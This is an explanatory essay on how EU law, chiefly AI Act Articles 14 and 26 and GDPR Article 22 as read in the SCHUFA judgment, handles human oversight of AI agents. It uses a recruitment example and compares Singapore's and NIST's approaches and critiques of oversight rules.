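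Most AI agents fall under the Act, but few are automatically high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by what they do. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices and triggers payments isn't, unless it also judges whether people are creditworthy. The classification doesn't depend on how fast the agents work or how many messages they exchange.

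Suppose the manufacturer advertises for a new buyer and 200 people apply. One agent summarises the CVs, a second scores the applicants, and a third writes a shortlist of five for the purchasing manager. The Act does give the company duties for this task.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do:

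| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the job applications |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it often misreads career breaks, and notices if it suddenly rejects everyone from one college. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust a ranking just because a machine produced it. |
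| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a place in a ranking. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview someone the agents left out. |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it safely | She can halt the screening before rejections go out. |

The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the company that uses the system.

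The provider has to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but doesn't have to show that they can resist it. Awareness may not achieve much, since doctors with training in AI still did worse when some of a language model's advice was wrong.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the staff may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would catch half of the false matches, the two together would catch 75% if their mistakes were independent, but only about half if the same resemblance always fooled both. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may be missing where a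 false match does the most harm.

The company that uses the system, called the deployer, has separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

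The two articles cover three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, namely information, competence and authority, but don't mention time. A lawyer could argue that time is part of the "necessary support", or that nobody can oversee anything effectively in 1.2 seconds, the average review time that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors. But neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions for each reviewer.

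It is also unclear how a regulator would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Planting errors would be one way to test this, but the two articles don't require it.

### Not before December 2027

These oversight duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed areas, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has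 been published* shows that the new schedule covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26.

Some other parts of the Act already apply to agents, such as transparency rules for agents that interact with people. These rules don't require anyone to supervise the agent.

### When a score is already the decision

The job applicants have some protection today under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

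An exception applies only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the agency for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

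The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) applied the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected people significantly because a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself was therefore the decision, even though someone at the bank might still have had to approve or refuse the loan.

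The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score. The bank would have to explain it but usually wouldn't know, so a person could be unable to get the explanation from anyone.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

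### Does the same reasoning cover an agent's recommendation?

The Court has not ruled on AI agents, so applying SCHUFA to them is an inference. In the recruitment example, the manager sees five applications and nobody looks at the other 195. Article 22 would probably cover those rejections even without SCHUFA, because no person took part in them.

SCHUFA becomes relevant if the company instead sends the manager all 200 applications with their scores and lets her decide each one. If she rejects 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 60, she seems to draw on the scores as strongly as the banks did. The agent's score could then count as the decision, and Article 22 would apply even though she signed it.

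Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling depended on the German court's finding of fact about how banks treated the scores. The Court accepted that finding and set no percentage. A similar case about agents would need records of what the manager did after low scores. But those records may not distinguish a manager who never reads the applications from one who reads them all and agrees with a good system.

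The concern about a gap also matters less if the manufacturer runs the agents itself, because the applicant can ask one company about both the score and the decision. It applies much more directly if the manufacturer rents the agents from a supplier that keeps its method secret, as SCHUFA did.

With several agents, the reasoning might also apply to earlier steps. If the first agent leaves a qualification out of its summary, and the second scores the applicant from that summary alone, the omission may have decided the outcome. Whether a summary could count as a decision is an open question. If the packaging suppliers are companies, they can't rely on Article 22, because it protects only people.

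### Which output, which person and which moment

In late 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the AI Act's definition of an AI system might not capture the autonomous actions of agents (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The European Commission now says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category but that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover them. It still calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary".

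Article 14 refers to the output of "the high-risk AI system" and doesn't mention agents inside it, so it leaves open which output in a chain the overseer has to check. If the manufacturer buys its three recruitment agents as one product, overseeing the final shortlist might be enough, but the overseer would miss any fault in the summaries that the shortlist doesn't reveal. If it buys them separately, the supplier of the summarising agent may never have intended it for recruitment, or given anyone a way to oversee that use.

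It is also unclear who can oversee an agent. One company may develop the model, a second may build the agent and a third may use it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what these companies know about one another's work. The deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so its monitoring duty is only as demanding as those instructions.

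When agents from different organisations deal with one another, there may be no overseer who can see the whole exchange. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) ask which agent has authority over another, and who is responsible if agents from several organisations pursue a shared goal by unlawful means, such as fixing prices. The paper promotes its own system for registering agents as the solution, but the questions would remain even if nobody adopted it.

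Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, but it also leaves open whether they should approve each action beforehand, watch as it happens or review it later. A stop button might satisfy the wording but be useless in an exchange that ends in under a minute. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it.

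Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can show effective oversight only if its software assigns a level of oversight to every proposed action and records what the responsible person received, what she decided and why. This goes beyond the text of Article 14, which requires a system that people can oversee effectively and doesn't mention recording each decision. But without such records, a regulator would struggle to tell whether someone had reviewed the actions carefully or approved 50 of them in ten seconds.

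Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. The provider has to assess the system before selling it, and can't know whether that assessment still holds if it can't detect the change. They describe this as the current legal position, but they wrote in April 2026, before the amendment. For recruitment agents, their conclusion now describes the law from December 2027.

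### Standards that nobody can follow yet

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into steps that a company can take and an auditor can check. A provider that follows an official European standard under the Act is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The standard on human oversight, provisionally named prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was still a confidential draft that had not reached public consultation, and that the European standards bodies aimed to finish it by the end of the year. They infer from the law, without describing the draft's contents, that any standard for Article 14 will have to deal with systems that take many steps on their own. They also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which expects that the standards "will likely fail to fully address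 risks from agents".

National authorities have started to fill the gap. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. The Spanish data protection authority issued 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that this guidance confirms a company remains legally responsible for how its agent handles personal data, however autonomously the agent works.

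Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a "traffic light" system, in which an agent's authority depends on the risk of the task. They also propose that the law list the legal acts that people may not delegate to agents. The list would settle the question of timing for those acts, because a person would have to perform them herself. It would not help with ordinary recommendations from agents, which people could still follow without checking.

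### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is more specific than Article 14 about when a person should step in, because it was written for agents. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, and require human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. An audit could reveal that the recruitment manager has stopped reading the applications, whereas a single training session on automation bias would not.

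The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's ordinary laws still apply to whatever a company's agents do.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. It creates no legal duty to have a person oversee an agent. The identity research could still help overseers, who can't properly judge an approval request without knowing which agent sent it and on whose authority.

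In October 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR is the only one of these rules on human involvement that binds a company that uses a recruitment agent. The AI Act's oversight duties will bind companies later, and the Singaporean framework and NIST's initiative don't bind them. A contract or another law can still make human review compulsory.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance, which governments use to justify faulty or controversial algorithms they might otherwise have to abandon, since officials can answer complaints by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

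Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the proposal.

His argument fits the recruitment example. If the scoring agent is poor at judging buyers, the company might hesitate to let it reject people alone. It may be comfortable using the agent once a manager signs each rejection, even if she catches hardly any mistakes. Applicants could then be worse off than if the law had no oversight rule and the company had kept the agent out of recruitment.

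The best defense of an oversight rule is that it gives people something to enforce. Patients could challenge Cigna partly because their health plan required a doctor's decision. Without that requirement, they would have had a weaker case against a fully automated denial. In SCHUFA, the Court likewise refused to let a bank's later decision remove people's protection.

Oversight can also improve, as it did when Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers a better approval screen. Green's evidence therefore doesn't show that human review must fail, and his proposal allows reviews that have passed a test.

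This reply is much weaker where nobody enforces the rule. Cigna expected few patients to appeal. An applicant who receives a rejection usually doesn't know that the manager spent two seconds on it, so she has no reason to complain. Until regulators test how many errors reviewers catch, companies can benefit from the reassurance Green describes without having to show that their oversight works.

### Blaming the nearest person

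Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Two of her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, she argues, attention centred on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had limited what the operators could understand and control.

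The purchasing manager could end up in this position. Suppose a rejected applicant proves that an agent overlooked ten years of experience in her CV. The company can truthfully answer that its manager had the authority to override the agent and approved the rejection, without mentioning that the manager had 199 other applications to decide that afternoon.

The law can instead place responsibility on organisations. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the employee who oversees the system. Courts can also stop companies from blaming the machine. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

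But a company can accept legal responsibility toward the applicant and still dismiss the manager. Elish's argument also covers this kind of blame, which a rule on liability doesn't prevent.

An overseer should not always escape blame, either. If the manager had an hour, the full application and the power to overturn the rejection, but approved it without opening the file, she is partly responsible for the mistake. It would be unfair to blame her in the same way if she had only two seconds and a score.

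A good record could show which of these happened by including her answer, what the screen displayed, how long she had and how many other decisions were waiting. If the company logs only her name and the time of her click, she will look responsible in either case.
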